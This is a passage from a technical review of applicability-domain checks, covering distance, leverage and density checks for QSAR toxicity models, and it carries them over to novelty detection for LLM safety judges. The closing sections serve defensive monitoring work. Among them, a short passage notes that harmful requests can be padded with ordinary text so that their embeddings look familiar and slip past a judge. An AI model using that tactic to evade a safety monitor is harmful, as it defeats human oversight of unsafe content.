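VEGA, a free platform with more than 100 QSAR models, combines several of these checks into an index from 0 to 1. Danieli, Colombo and colleagues (2023) describe and test this index in *The VEGA Tool to Check the Applicability Domain Gives Greater Confidence*. The team included VEGA's developers and staff of the European Food Safety Authority.

VEGA calculates the index for a new molecule using the two or three most similar substances with known values. It checks how similar they are, how accurately the model predicts them, and whether their measured values agree with the model's prediction for the new molecule. It also looks for rare fragments and for descriptors outside the training range, and some models have further checks. An index above 0.85 generally counts as high and one below 0.75 as low, although the thresholds vary between models.

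Danieli and colleagues give two examples. For trifluralin, a herbicide, the model predicted the highest dose that causes no observed harm to the liver. For diethylnitrosamine, an industrial chemical, a different model predicted the Henry's law constant, which measures how readily a substance escapes from water into air. The errors and gaps in the table are in logarithmic units, so a value of 1 means a factor of ten.

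| Measure | Trifluralin | Diethylnitrosamine |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 1.000 | 0.309 |
| Similarity of the closest substances | 0.975 | 0.773 |
| Model's error on those substances | 0.486 | 0.452 |
| Gap between the prediction and their measured values | 0.470 | 1.860 |
| Fragment score (1 means no rare or unknown fragments) | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Actual error of the prediction | 0.15 | 0.50 |

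The models were about equally accurate on the closest substances in both cases, so that check alone would not have shown which prediction to doubt. The other checks cast doubt on the prediction for diethylnitrosamine, because none of the closest substances contained its nitrosamine group and their measured values were far from the prediction. Even a perfect index doesn't guarantee an exact answer. The model put trifluralin's harmless dose at 221 mg per kg of body weight, but the measured value was 154, so the herbicide looked safer than it was.

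Danieli and colleagues tested the index more widely, using substances outside each model's training set. VEGA normally searches its test data for similar substances too, so they switched this off to stop it from finding the molecule it was assessing. In all but one of the models that classify substances by their toxicity to humans, predictions with a high index were the most accurate. But in two of these models, predictions with a low index were somewhat more accurate than those with a moderate one. For many models that predict numerical values for toxicity, the test sets were too small to show whether the index worked, often with fewer than ten substances.

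*Comparison of seven in silico tools for evaluating of daphnia and fish acute toxicity* gives more mixed evidence on domain checks. Keeping only predictions inside the domain clearly improved accuracy when the tools predicted numerical values, but not when they sorted chemicals into categories. Of the seven tools, VEGA left the most chemicals without a usable prediction for water fleas and was the most accurate on the rest, as expected from a narrow domain.

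Users also choose their own thresholds. *Establishing Proposition 65 Safe Harbor Levels for Estragole and Methyleugenol in Cosmetics* accepted VEGA predictions with an index of 0.70 or more, although Danieli and colleagues class anything below 0.75 as low.

VEGA reports the individual checks as well as the index, so a user can see why a score is low and sometimes overrule it. For example, the score may be low because the model predicts that the new molecule is non-toxic while a similar substance is toxic. If that substance is toxic because of a fragment that the new molecule lacks, the user can disregard it and trust the prediction.

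### Models without a stated domain

Many developers still don't say where their models apply. In *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models to Predict Thyroid Hormone*, Evangelista and Papa (2025) examined 86 models of how chemicals disrupt the thyroid, from 30 papers published between 2010 and 2024. They found no explicit domain for 32 of them (about 37%), which they called alarming.

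Some of these omissions are less serious. Four of the models cover only polychlorinated biphenyls (a family of industrial pollutants) or closely related compounds, so their intended scope is fairly obvious. The developers of nine others checked afterwards how well their training data covered known pesticides, cosmetics and drugs. Even leaving out these 13 models, 19 of the 86 lack a domain.

Developers measured accuracy much more consistently, testing 83 of the 86 models on data they had not used for training. A user of one of the 32 models may therefore know its accuracy on the test set but have no stated way to tell whether a new chemical resembles the ones in that set.

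The other 54 models have explicit domains, but their developers defined them in different ways. Some used the range of each descriptor, and others used similarity to known molecules or the model's confidence. The most common method was leverage, which measures how far a molecule is from the centre of the training data. The same chemical could be inside the domain by one method and outside it by another. ECHA has no plans to impose a common definition, because experts have failed for years to agree on the best one.

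## How do distance and density checks work?

Distance and density checks turn an input into a list of numbers and calculate a novelty score from that list, so the same formulas can work for a toxicity model or a safety judge. Two checks can disagree about the same chemical because they measure closeness differently.

An example with two features shows how the calculations differ. The reference points are (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (3,3). The first four are the corners of a square, and (3,3) lies well away from them. There are three new inputs to check:

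- (2,2), in the gap between the square and the distant point
- (0,2), just above the square
- (3,1), two units from its closest reference points

For a molecule, the two numbers might be weight and solubility. For a text, they would be two of the many numbers in its embedding.

### Ranges and hulls

The simplest check is the bounding box, which uses the lowest and highest value of each feature in the reference set. An input passes if all its features lie within those ranges. Both features here run from 0 to 3, so all three inputs pass.

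The box doesn't account for how the features vary together. In the reference set they tend to rise together, yet the box would accept even (3,0). Principal component analysis (PCA) helps by rotating the axes to follow the directions in which the data vary most, so that one axis runs along the diagonal and the other across it. No reference point is more than 0.71 from the diagonal, but (0,2) and (3,1) are 1.41 from it, so a box on the rotated axes rejects them.

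The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains every reference point. In the example, its corners are (0,0), (1,0), (3,3) and (0,1). The input (2,2) is inside it and the other two are outside. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) points out that a hull becomes harder to compute as features are added, and that neither boxes nor hulls reveal empty regions inside them. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reference points lie on a circle and the hull includes the empty middle.

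### Distance from the centre

Another option is to measure how far an input x is from the centroid μ, the average of the reference points. The ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance is:

d(x) = √( Σ (x_j − μ_j)² )

The centroid in the example is (1,1), and the distances are 1.41 for (2,2), 1.41 for (0,2) and 2.00 for (3,1).

Mahalanobis distance also takes account of the shape of the data:

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

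Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. In the example both variances are 1.2 and the covariance is 1.0. For an input that differs from the centroid by a on the first feature and b on the second, the formula becomes:

D² = (1.2a² − 2ab + 1.2b²) / 0.44

For (2,2), a and b are both 1, so D² is 0.4/0.44 and D is 0.95. For (0,2), a is −1 and b is 1, so D² is 4.4/0.44 and D is 3.16. For (3,1), D is 3.30. The inputs (2,2) and (0,2) are at the same straight-line distance from the centroid, but D is more than three times as large for (0,2) because it lies across the main direction of the data.

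Leverage, the most common check in the thyroid models, is closely related. Rakhimbekova, Madzhidov and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehensive Analysis of Applicability Domains of QSPR Models for Chemical Reactions*, give the formula and the usual warning limit:

h = xᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x

h* = 3(M + 1)/N

X is the table of reference examples, with N examples and M features. If X includes a column of ones for the model's constant term, the average leverage in the reference set is (M + 1)/N, and the limit is three times that average. With this column, leverage equals (1 + D²)/N, where D is the Mahalanobis distance calculated above. In the example, the limit is 1.8 and the leverages are 0.38, 2.20 and 2.38, so only (2,2), at 0.38, is within the limit. The equivalent limit for Mahalanobis distance is √(3M + 2), or 2.83 in the example.

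The limit can also come from statistical theory. If the reference data follow a multivariate bell curve, D² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. With two features, 95% of such data have a distance below 2.45. Real data rarely fit the curve this closely. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026) used Mahalanobis distance to filter artificial recipes for a cement substitute. It set its limit using 15 degrees of freedom but called the result a heuristic screen, not a formal probabilistic boundary.

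Mahalanobis distance can be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, when it should be higher. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) measured it on a neural network's representations of skin-lesion images. In all 13 saved versions of the network, the median distance was lower for images from a new dataset than for test images from the familiar one. In one group of versions, the median squared distance was 8.57 for the new images and 13.50 for the familiar ones.

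### Distance from the nearest examples

A nearest-neighbour check ignores the centre and averages the distances from an input to its k closest reference examples. Neves, Braga and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning-driven research for drug discovery*, used a common formula for the threshold in their models of antimalarial drugs:

D_T = ȳ + Zσ

To find ȳ and σ, the developer measures how far each reference example is from its nearest neighbours, then takes the mean and standard deviation of those distances. Z controls how strict the check is and is usually 0.5.

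With one neighbour, the reference distances in the example are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2.83. Their mean is 1.37 and their standard deviation is 0.73, so the threshold is 1.73. The new inputs (2,2), (0,2) and (3,1) are 1.41, 1.00 and 2.00 from their nearest neighbours, so the first two pass and the third fails. If Z were 0, the threshold would drop to 1.37 and (2,2) would also fail. If Z were 1, it would rise to 2.10 and all three would pass.

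The distant point (3,3) raises this threshold considerably. Without it, the four remaining distances would all be 1, the threshold would be 1.00, and only (0,2) would pass. So one odd example in a reference set can loosen the check for every input.

Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013), in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, avoid this by giving each reference point its own threshold:

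1. For each reference point, average the distances to its k nearest neighbours.
2. Find the lower and upper quartiles of those averages, Q1 and Q3, and calculate a reference value, Q3 + 1.5(Q3 − Q1).
3. For each reference point i, average the distances to all neighbours within the reference value. The result is its threshold, t_i. A point with no neighbours that close gets the smallest threshold in the set.
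4. Accept a new input if its distance to at least one reference point i is no more than t_i.

With one neighbour, both quartiles in the example are 1, so the reference value is also 1. Each corner of the square has two neighbours at that distance and gets a threshold of 1. The point (3,3) has none, so it gets the smallest threshold, which is also 1. Only (0,2) passes. Inputs very close to the isolated point still pass, but that point no longer loosens the limit elsewhere.

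The number of reference points that satisfy step 4 also indicates how well the reference set covers the surrounding region. For (0,2) that number is one, so (0,2) only just passes. Sahigara and colleagues found that the results depended little on k unless k was very small, and suggested the cube root of the number of reference points as the default k.

Distance doesn't have to be Euclidean. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two lists of numbers:

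cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity treats (2,2) as identical to (1,1), and (0,2) as identical to (0,1), because in each pair one point is a multiple of the other. The closest match for (3,1) is (1,0), with a similarity of 0.95.

Chemists often describe a molecule with a fingerprint, a long list that records which structural fragments it contains. They compare fingerprints using Tanimoto similarity:

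T = c / (a + b − c)

Here a and b are the numbers of fragments in the two molecules, and c is the number they share. Two molecules with 8 and 10 fragments, 6 of them shared, have a similarity of 6/12, or 0.5. Fragments that neither molecule contains don't affect the result, which matters because often only a few per cent of a fingerprint's entries are non-zero, as Adamczyk and Staniszewski (2026) note in *Scikit-fingerprints*. Their free software library has 11 domain checks, including boxes, hulls, leverage and nearest neighbours.

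Tanimoto similarity also has a version for counts, x·y / (x·x + y·y − x·y). If the coordinates in the example were counts of two fragments, the highest similarity to any reference point would be 0.86 for (2,2), 0.67 for (0,2) and 0.75 for (3,1), so (3,1) would be more familiar than (0,2) by this measure.

### Density

The distance to the nearest example doesn't show whether an input has one reference example nearby or a hundred. Kernel density estimation takes this into account by placing a small hill, called a kernel, on each reference point and adding up their heights at the new input. With Gaussian kernels, the sum is:

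S(x) = Σ exp( −‖x − x_i‖² / 2h² )

The bandwidth h sets the width of the hills. Dividing S by N(2πh²)^(M/2) turns it into a probability density but doesn't change how the inputs rank.

With a bandwidth of 1, the five reference points contribute 0.14, 0.08, 0.61, 0.37 and 0.01 at (0,2), for a total of 1.20. The total is 0.92 at (2,2) and 0.37 at (3,1).

The scores depend on the kernel's shape and width. Schultz and colleagues use the Epanechnikov kernel, which is proportional to 1 − (distance/h)² within the bandwidth h and zero beyond it. With a bandwidth of 1, all three inputs would score zero, because none is less than one unit from a reference point. With a bandwidth of 2, the scores would be 1.00, 1.25 and 0.

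The threshold also depends on whether each reference point's own hill counts toward its score. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the lowest Gaussian score in the reference set, which belongs to (3,3). That point scores 1.02 if its own hill counts and 0.02 if it doesn't. A threshold of 1.02 rejects (2,2) and (3,1), while 0.02 accepts everything. Leaving out each point's own hill makes the comparison fair, since a new input has no hill of its own.

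A Gaussian mixture replaces the many small hills with a few larger ones:

p(x) = Σ w_k N(x; μ_k, Σ_k)

Each component of the mixture has a weight, a centre and a covariance matrix. With only one component, the mixture ranks inputs in the same order as Mahalanobis distance. Suppose there are two components, one covering the square with a weight of 0.8 and the other covering (3,3) with a weight of 0.2, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. Of the points (0,2), (2,2) and (3,1), the density is highest at (0,2), about 30% lower at (2,2) and about 99% lower at (3,1). The developer has to choose the number of components and their minimum width. Without a minimum, a component could shrink around a single data point, and its density there could grow without limit.

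A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the well-filled regions. It accepts an input if this score is positive:

f(x) = Σ α_i K(x_i, x) − ρ

K is a kernel like the ones above. Training sets the weights α_i, many of which may be zero, and the cutoff ρ. A setting called ν limits the share of reference examples that can fall outside the boundary. If all the weights are equal, the one-class machine is a kernel density check with a threshold. The one-class machine can be very strict. When Rakhimbekova and colleagues tuned several checks to catch badly predicted chemical reactions, most accepted 70% to 95% of the reactions, but the one-class machine accepted only 29% to 68%.

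### Why the checks disagree

The table compares the results for the example. The centroid check's limit is the mean reference distance plus half a standard deviation, and the Mahalanobis check's limit is equivalent to the leverage warning. The kernel check's limit is the lowest score among the reference points, where each point's score includes its own hill.

| Check | Limit | (2,2) | (0,2) | (3,1) |
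|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | 0 to 3 | pass | pass | pass |
| Convex hull | inside | pass | fail | fail |
| Distance to centroid | at most 1.71 | 1.41, pass | 1.41, pass | 2.00, fail |
| Mahalanobis distance | at most 2.83 | 0.95, pass | 3.16, fail | 3.30, fail |
| Nearest neighbour | at most 1.73 | 1.41, pass | 1.00, pass | 2.00, fail |
| Locally adapted thresholds | at most 1.00 | 1.41, fail | 1.00, pass | 2.00, fail |
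| Gaussian kernel sum | at least 1.02 | 0.92, fail | 1.20, pass | 0.37, fail |

Mahalanobis distance treats the reference set as a single cloud stretched along the diagonal, so an input in the gap at (2,2) looks typical. The stretch comes entirely from (3,3), and without that point the distance of (2,2) would rise from 0.95 to 4.24, while that of (0,2) would stay at 3.16. Nearest-neighbour and density checks score (0,2) as more typical than (2,2) because it is closer to the square, whatever the overall shape of the data.

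Which answer is more useful depends on the model. In a linear regression, the variance of the estimated value at x is proportional to the leverage of x. If the true relationship is linear, the estimate at (0,2) therefore has almost six times the variance of the estimate at (2,2). A flexible model that relies on nearby examples has more of them to use at (0,2) than at (2,2).

A feature's units can also change the result. If the first feature were recorded in units ten times smaller, its values would be ten times larger. The nearest-neighbour check would accept (3,1) and reject (2,2), because differences in the first feature would far outweigh differences in the others. Mahalanobis distance would not change. Developers who use Euclidean distance usually standardise each feature first, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

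### A comparison on real chemicals

In 2012, Sahigara and colleagues compared these checks on two models of the bioconcentration factor, which measures how much a substance builds up in an organism relative to the surrounding water. The developers had trained both models on 378 substances, with five descriptors per model. One test set contained 95 substances chosen at random from the same source. The other contained 108 substances from the EPI Suite software package, and these were less like the training data.

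The table gives the results for the first model. Q² measures how accurate the model is on the accepted substances, and a perfect score is 1. The distance checks reject anything beyond the 95th percentile of the training distances.

| Check | Rejected of 95 | Q² | Rejected of 108 | Q² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.797 | 0 | 0.616 |
| Bounding box | 0 | 0.797 | 2 | 0.678 |
| PCA bounding box | 2 | 0.804 | 3 | 0.688 |
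| Convex hull | 22 | 0.789 | 31 | 0.721 |
| Euclidean distance to centroid | 7 | 0.802 | 12 | 0.718 |
| Mahalanobis distance to centroid | 6 | 0.791 | 5 | 0.624 |
| Five nearest neighbours, Euclidean | 8 | 0.797 | 13 | 0.745 |
| Gaussian kernel density | 29 | 0.831 | 46 | 0.766 |

On the 95 similar substances, most checks made almost no difference to accuracy. They helped more on the EPI Suite set, but much of the gain came from rejecting a few very poor predictions. At one of the looser thresholds, rejecting a single substance raised Q² from 0.616 to 0.676.

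The kernel check gave the highest accuracy but rejected 43% of the EPI Suite substances. The typical error was 0.37 logarithmic units higher on the substances it rejected than on those it accepted, compared with a difference of 0.75 for Euclidean distance to the centroid. So many of its extra rejections were substances that the model predicted fairly well. Mahalanobis distance did worst. With the second model, errors on both test sets were smaller for the substances it rejected than for those it accepted.

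In 2013, Sahigara and colleagues tested the locally adapted thresholds on the same 95 substances. With k set to 15, the thresholds rejected four substances and Q² was 0.803. A single threshold based on five neighbours rejected eight, and Q² was 0.797. Six of the 95 predictions had unusually large errors, but the local thresholds rejected only one of those six substances, because the other five were similar enough to the training data to pass.

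In the same study, the bandwidth also made a large difference to how many substances the check rejected. A Gaussian kernel check rejected 10 of the 95 substances with a bandwidth of 0.462 and 29 with an optimised bandwidth of 0.237.

No check is best on every dataset. Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, accepted test examples from least to most novel until the average error reached a fixed limit. On California house prices, they could accept 68% of the examples when they measured novelty by leverage and 36% when they used the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. On Boston house prices the order reversed, with 60% for leverage and 72% for the neighbour distance. Averaged over five datasets, the figures were 48% for leverage, 46% for the neighbour distance and 23% for cosine similarity.

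### What a threshold costs

The 2012 study also tested several thresholds for the same score. The table shows the results for Euclidean distance to the centroid, again with the first model.

| Threshold | Value | Rejected of 95 | Q² | Rejected of 108 | Q² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times the mean training distance | 1.018 | 0 | 0.797 | 1 | 0.676 |
| Largest training distance | 0.942 | 0 | 0.797 | 4 | 0.703 |
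| Twice the mean | 0.679 | 7 | 0.802 | 12 | 0.718 |
| 95th percentile | 0.663 | 7 | 0.802 | 12 | 0.718 |
| Mean plus half a standard deviation | 0.423 | 15 | 0.791 | 36 | 0.741 |

Moving from the 95th percentile to the strictest threshold tripled the rejections on the EPI Suite set and improved accuracy slightly. On the more familiar set, it doubled the rejections and slightly reduced accuracy. Sahigara and colleagues preferred the 95th percentile.

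The advantage of a percentile cutoff is that it rejects a known share of the reference set. The 95th percentile rejects 5%, so a much higher rejection rate on new inputs suggests that they differ from the reference set. The share rejected by "mean plus half a standard deviation" depends on how the distances are distributed. If they followed a bell curve, it would be about 31% of the reference set. Neves and colleagues, who used this rule, accepted 77% to 87% of their test compounds. Both cutoffs are still used for nearest-neighbour distances. *Protecting your skin*, which predicts skin irritation, uses the mean plus half a standard deviation, and *Determinants of protein corona adsorption and abundance revealed by interpretable machine learning* uses the 95th percentile.

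Limits for Tanimoto similarity vary just as much. *Machine Learning Exploration of Food-Derived Chemical Space for Potential Nutritional Metabolic Regulators* requires a similarity of at least 0.35 to the closest known compound, while *Graph Neural Networks vs. Traditional QSAR* requires 0.5 and adds a distance check. *Machine learning-based prediction of SARS-CoV-2 bioactivity* used a limit of 0.40, which 243 of 265 compounds met.

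Developers can easily make a mistake when they apply a distance formula to similarities. Adding half a standard deviation raises the limit, which makes a distance check accept more inputs but a similarity check accept fewer. The limit also depends on which pairs are averaged. *Optimizing skin sensitization prediction across activity cliffs* averages the similarity of all pairs of training compounds, then compares the result with a new compound's similarity to its five nearest neighbours. Nearest neighbours are more alike than random pairs, so this limit is easier to pass than one averaged over nearest neighbours. In the five-point example, the mean distance is 2.11 over all pairs and 1.37 over nearest neighbours, and a limit of 2.11 would accept all three inputs.

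None of these rules shows how accurate the model will be on the inputs it accepts. To find out, a developer can sort labelled examples from outside the reference set by novelty and calculate the error among the accepted ones at each possible threshold.

Rejecting many inputs sometimes improves predictions only slightly. *Predicting Micropollutant Removal in Wastewater Treatment Based on Molecular Structure* ranked molecules by their similarity to the closest training molecule. Rejecting the least similar 75% reduced the typical error only from 0.67 to 0.60. In *QSAR Models for Predicting Oral Bioavailability and Volume of Distribution*, a similarity limit of 0.35 rejected 35% of the compounds and raised Q² from 0.39 to 0.43.

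The threshold also depends on the measure a developer optimises. When Rakhimbekova and colleagues tuned their checks to maximise the difference in error between rejected and accepted reactions, the checks accepted 94% to 100% of all reactions. Rejecting only a few terrible predictions can make that difference large. Most checks rejected more reactions when tuned to detect badly predicted ones.

### Testing a density check against chemistry and error

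Schultz and colleagues tested whether kernel density could identify unsuitable inputs in models of material properties. They standardised the features and converted density into a score from 0 to 1:

d(x) = 1 − KDE(x) / (highest KDE of any reference example)

A score of 0 means the input is as well covered as the densest part of the reference set. With the kernel used here, a score of 1 means no reference example lies within the bandwidth.

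In one test, the researchers labelled chemical classes of materials as similar or dissimilar to the reference set and chose the threshold on d that best separated the two groups. They held out each reference material when scoring it, and balanced the test so that half the cases were similar. In the table, precision is the share of accepted materials that were similar, and recall is the share of similar materials that the check accepted.

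| Reference set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Irradiated steels | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Steels tested for strength | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Copper-based superconductors | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Low-temperature superconductors | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Iron-based superconductors | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Metals containing a single impurity atom | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The near-perfect results for steels are less impressive than they look, because the dissimilar group contained only 15 alloys, ten of them based on copper or aluminium. The metals with impurities were harder to separate, partly because lanthanides scored as more similar than the researchers expected. Raising precision to 95% on that dataset meant lowering the threshold to 0.45, which reduced recall to 0.20, so the check would reject four out of five suitable materials.

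Another test used the model's errors. A prediction counted as good if its error was smaller than the property's mean absolute deviation, roughly the error from always guessing the average. To get enough unfamiliar inputs, the researchers divided the data into clusters and left out whole clusters during training. They tested four types of model on five datasets and chose each threshold to maximise F1:

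F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 was above 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations, but this overstates how well the check worked. With the random forest for superconductors, 62% of predictions were good and the check accepted all of them, which gave a precision of 0.62, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.77. In seven of the 20 combinations, the chosen threshold had a recall of 1.00 and no better precision than accepting everything. The check worked much better elsewhere, such as with the random forest for metals with impurities, where 57% of all predictions were good, compared with 96% of the accepted ones, and the check kept 89% of the good predictions.

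Density was better at separating useful predictions from useless ones than at finding the most accurate. On an artificial dataset, precision fell from 0.93 to 0.19 when the researchers reduced the error allowed in a good prediction to a hundredth of the original limit.

Results were more consistent for groups of predictions, where chance errors partly cancel out. The researchers divided predictions into ten groups by d and compared each group's typical error with that of guessing the average. A single threshold separated good groups from bad ones perfectly in 16 of the 20 combinations, although they acknowledge that choosing the threshold on the same groups could exaggerate this result. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) applied the method to new data and also found larger errors at higher d.

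A density check can't detect a model that has learned nothing. When Schultz and colleagues shuffled the training answers, the model did worse than guessing the average at every level of density, so no threshold could help. The check also worked less well with many features. F1 was about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 features than with larger sets of up to 1,000, and the researchers recommended keeping the number modest. They tested the check only on tabular data with defined features. For text, they suggested applying it to a neural network's internal representations, but had not tried this.

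## What changes when the inputs are texts instead of molecules?

The checks in the last section need a list of numbers for each input, and an embedding supplies one for a text. The other parts of a toxicity model also have counterparts in a safety judge, but none of the comparisons is exact.

| Toxicity model | Safety judge | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Measured endpoint, such as toxicity to fish | Written harm policy | An operator can rewrite the policy at any time |
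| Molecule | Prompt and response | People can reword a request to get past the judge |
| Descriptors | Embedding | A single number in an embedding usually has no clear meaning, unlike a molecule's weight |
| Experimental value | Human label | The label rests on judgement |
| Training set | Reference set | Developers often don't publish a guard model's training data |

A chemist can check a doubtful result by repeating the experiment, but a harm label can only be checked against another judgement. The researchers in the jailbreak audit disagreed with 5% of the labelling service's decisions that they reviewed. If they were right each time, a perfect judge would still have been marked wrong on about 5% of those labels.

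A policy change can make old labels wrong without changing any text. Novelty scores from a separate embedding model would stay the same even if the judge's accuracy fell, so the operator has to relabel the affected examples and measure accuracy again.

An attacker can make a harmful request fit a model's domain by surrounding it with ordinary text until its embedding lies close to harmless examples. This kind of evasion has no counterpart in chemistry, because molecules don't change their structure to fit a model's domain.

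### Choosing a reference set

Even researchers struggle to find inputs that are new to an existing guard model, because developers train these models on vast safety datasets. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own guard models on data that left out seven kinds of failure. An operator who uses someone else's judge can't choose what its training data leaves out.

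The operator can instead use their own labelled examples as the reference set, recording whether the judge's verdict on each one matches the label.

A chemist can say that a molecule resembles those the model learned from, whereas the operator can say only that an input resembles those on which the judge did well in testing. Resemblance to tested inputs is more direct evidence of accuracy, and the OECD likewise gives more weight to related substances outside the training set. But this evidence applies only to the version of the judge, the instructions and the policy that the operator tested. The judge is untested on inputs far from the reference set, though it may still handle them well.

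The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of similar examples. If the judge was right on 48 of the 50 closest ones, its measured accuracy on those examples is 96%, but its true accuracy on similar texts could plausibly be from about 86% to 99%.

Feng and colleagues show how much a few examples can change what a novelty check flags. They translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, and their guard model flagged none of them. When they added a Mahalanobis check based on English conversations, the two together flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data cut that to 7.6%.

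The 20 examples fixed the false alarms, but they don't show how often the guard model misses harmful content in Swahili. An operator who adds examples only to stop false alarms could make a whole language count as familiar without having tested the judge on it. To avoid this, the operator needs both harmful and harmless examples of each kind of input.

### Choosing what to embed

Embeddings can come from a separate model or from the judge itself. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or part of a word). To get one list for the whole text, developers can average the hidden states or use the last token's.

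*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compared 33 embeddings for finding unusual texts, varying the model and the way of combining tokens. Results depended heavily on embedding quality. With embeddings from large language models, simple methods such as nearest neighbours did as well as detectors based on deep learning. An operator may therefore gain more from comparing embeddings than from building a complicated detector.

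A separate embedding model works even if the operator can't access the judge's hidden states, and it doesn't change when the developer updates the judge. But it may treat two texts as similar even though the judge processes them very differently. Hidden states reflect the judge's own processing, although the operator has to recompute them for the whole reference set after every update.

Training can also erase differences from the hidden states. If the difference between user and assistant never mattered in training, the judge may stop encoding who is speaking. A threat from the assistant could then get almost the same hidden state as a threat from the user, and no distance formula could separate them.

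Feng and colleagues suspect something similar happened in their experiments. In one of their guard models, the hidden states for familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Extremely flattering responses fell along the same line, although the training data contained none. Even so, the trained guard model's hidden states worked better for detecting unfamiliar conversations than those of a model without guard training.

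The operator must also decide which part of the conversation to embed. An embedding of the prompt alone can't reveal an unusual response to an ordinary question. The response alone may be ambiguous, since "two spoonfuls should be enough" could refer to sugar or poison. Embedding the pair covers both, but a long response can outweigh a short prompt. If the prompt has 20 tokens and the response has 480, the prompt contributes only 4% of a simple average over tokens. One solution is to calculate separate novelty scores for the prompt, the response and the pair.

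Adding the policy to a separate model's embedding helps little if the policy is the same for every input, because it only makes the embeddings more alike. An operator with several policies can keep a set of labels for each and use only the set for the policy in force. But if the judge reads the policy before the conversation, rewording the policy may shift the judge's hidden states, so the operator has to recompute the reference set after each change.

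### Distances in thousands of dimensions

The examples in the last section had two features, but OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large represents a text with 3,072 numbers. With that many, distances can become almost useless. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, show that a point with d independent standard Gaussian coordinates lies about √d from the centre on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.71. Distances between two such points are √2 times as large, which gives:

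average distance ≈ √(2d), standard deviation ≈ 1

For 3,072 coordinates, the average distance between random points is 78.4 and the standard deviation is only 1.3% of that, compared with 52% for two coordinates. The closest of 10,000 random points would typically be only about 4% closer than average, so identifying the "nearest neighbour" would tell us very little.

Mahalanobis distance also requires inverting a covariance matrix. For d features, the matrix has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, or about 4.7 million for 3,072 features. With 500 reference examples, at least 2,573 directions would have no measured variance, so the matrix would have no inverse.

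Distances between real embeddings vary more relative to their average because the coordinates are far from independent. Texts differ in fewer ways than an embedding has coordinates, so the data have a lower intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary. Radovanović and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of 50 datasets. One set of spoken letters had 617 features but an intrinsic dimension of about 14. With 14 independent Gaussian coordinates, the standard deviation of the distances would be 19% of the average distance.

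Principal component analysis can reduce an embedding to the directions in which the reference set varies most. With 50 directions, the covariance matrix has only 1,275 distinct entries. Another remedy, shrinkage, keeps every direction but mixes the measured covariance matrix Σ with a simpler one:

Σ_λ = (1 − λ)Σ + λvI

Here v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, and λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose v is 1 and one direction has a measured variance of 0.001, perhaps because of too few examples. An input that differs from the average by 0.5 in that direction adds 250 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. Setting λ to 0.1 reduces that to about 2.5.

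Both remedies can also remove useful information. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, fine-tuned a model to recognise 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant. Familiar requests clustered tightly around 150 centres, so they varied mainly in about 150 directions. Unfamiliar requests stood out in directions where familiar requests barely varied. Keeping only the directions with the most variance would discard those differences, and heavy shrinkage would weaken them. The operator therefore has to test how much reduction or shrinkage helps.

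Embeddings can also be anisotropic, meaning they point in similar directions instead of spreading out evenly. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured this as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words, which would be zero if the directions were evenly spread. The average was about 0.6 in most of GPT-2's middle layers and almost 1 in its last layer. Ethayarajh credits Mimno and Thompson (2017) with finding that older word embeddings also lie in a "narrow cone."

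An anisotropic embedding can make unrelated texts look alike. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a shared part and an individual part perpendicular to it, and the shared part is three times as long. Two unrelated texts then have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Subtracting the shared part reduces the similarity to about zero. Mu and Viswanath proposed a version of this remedy in 2018, which *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes as subtracting the average embedding and removing the few strongest shared directions. Subtracting the average doesn't change Euclidean or Mahalanobis distances, because it moves every point by the same amount.

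A fixed similarity limit can't be reused across models because their anisotropy varies so much. *Kronecker Embeddings* compared six recent models and found that GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next highest. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) found that increasing anisotropy improved fine-tuned models' performance on language tasks, so it isn't always harmful. However, those tasks did not include novelty detection.

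Hubs, which are points among the nearest neighbours of unusually many other points, can also mislead a nearest-neighbour check. Radovanović and colleagues explain that as the number of dimensions grows, a point slightly closer than most to the centre of the data becomes closer to almost every other point. Other points, which they call antihubs, are almost never among another point's nearest neighbours.

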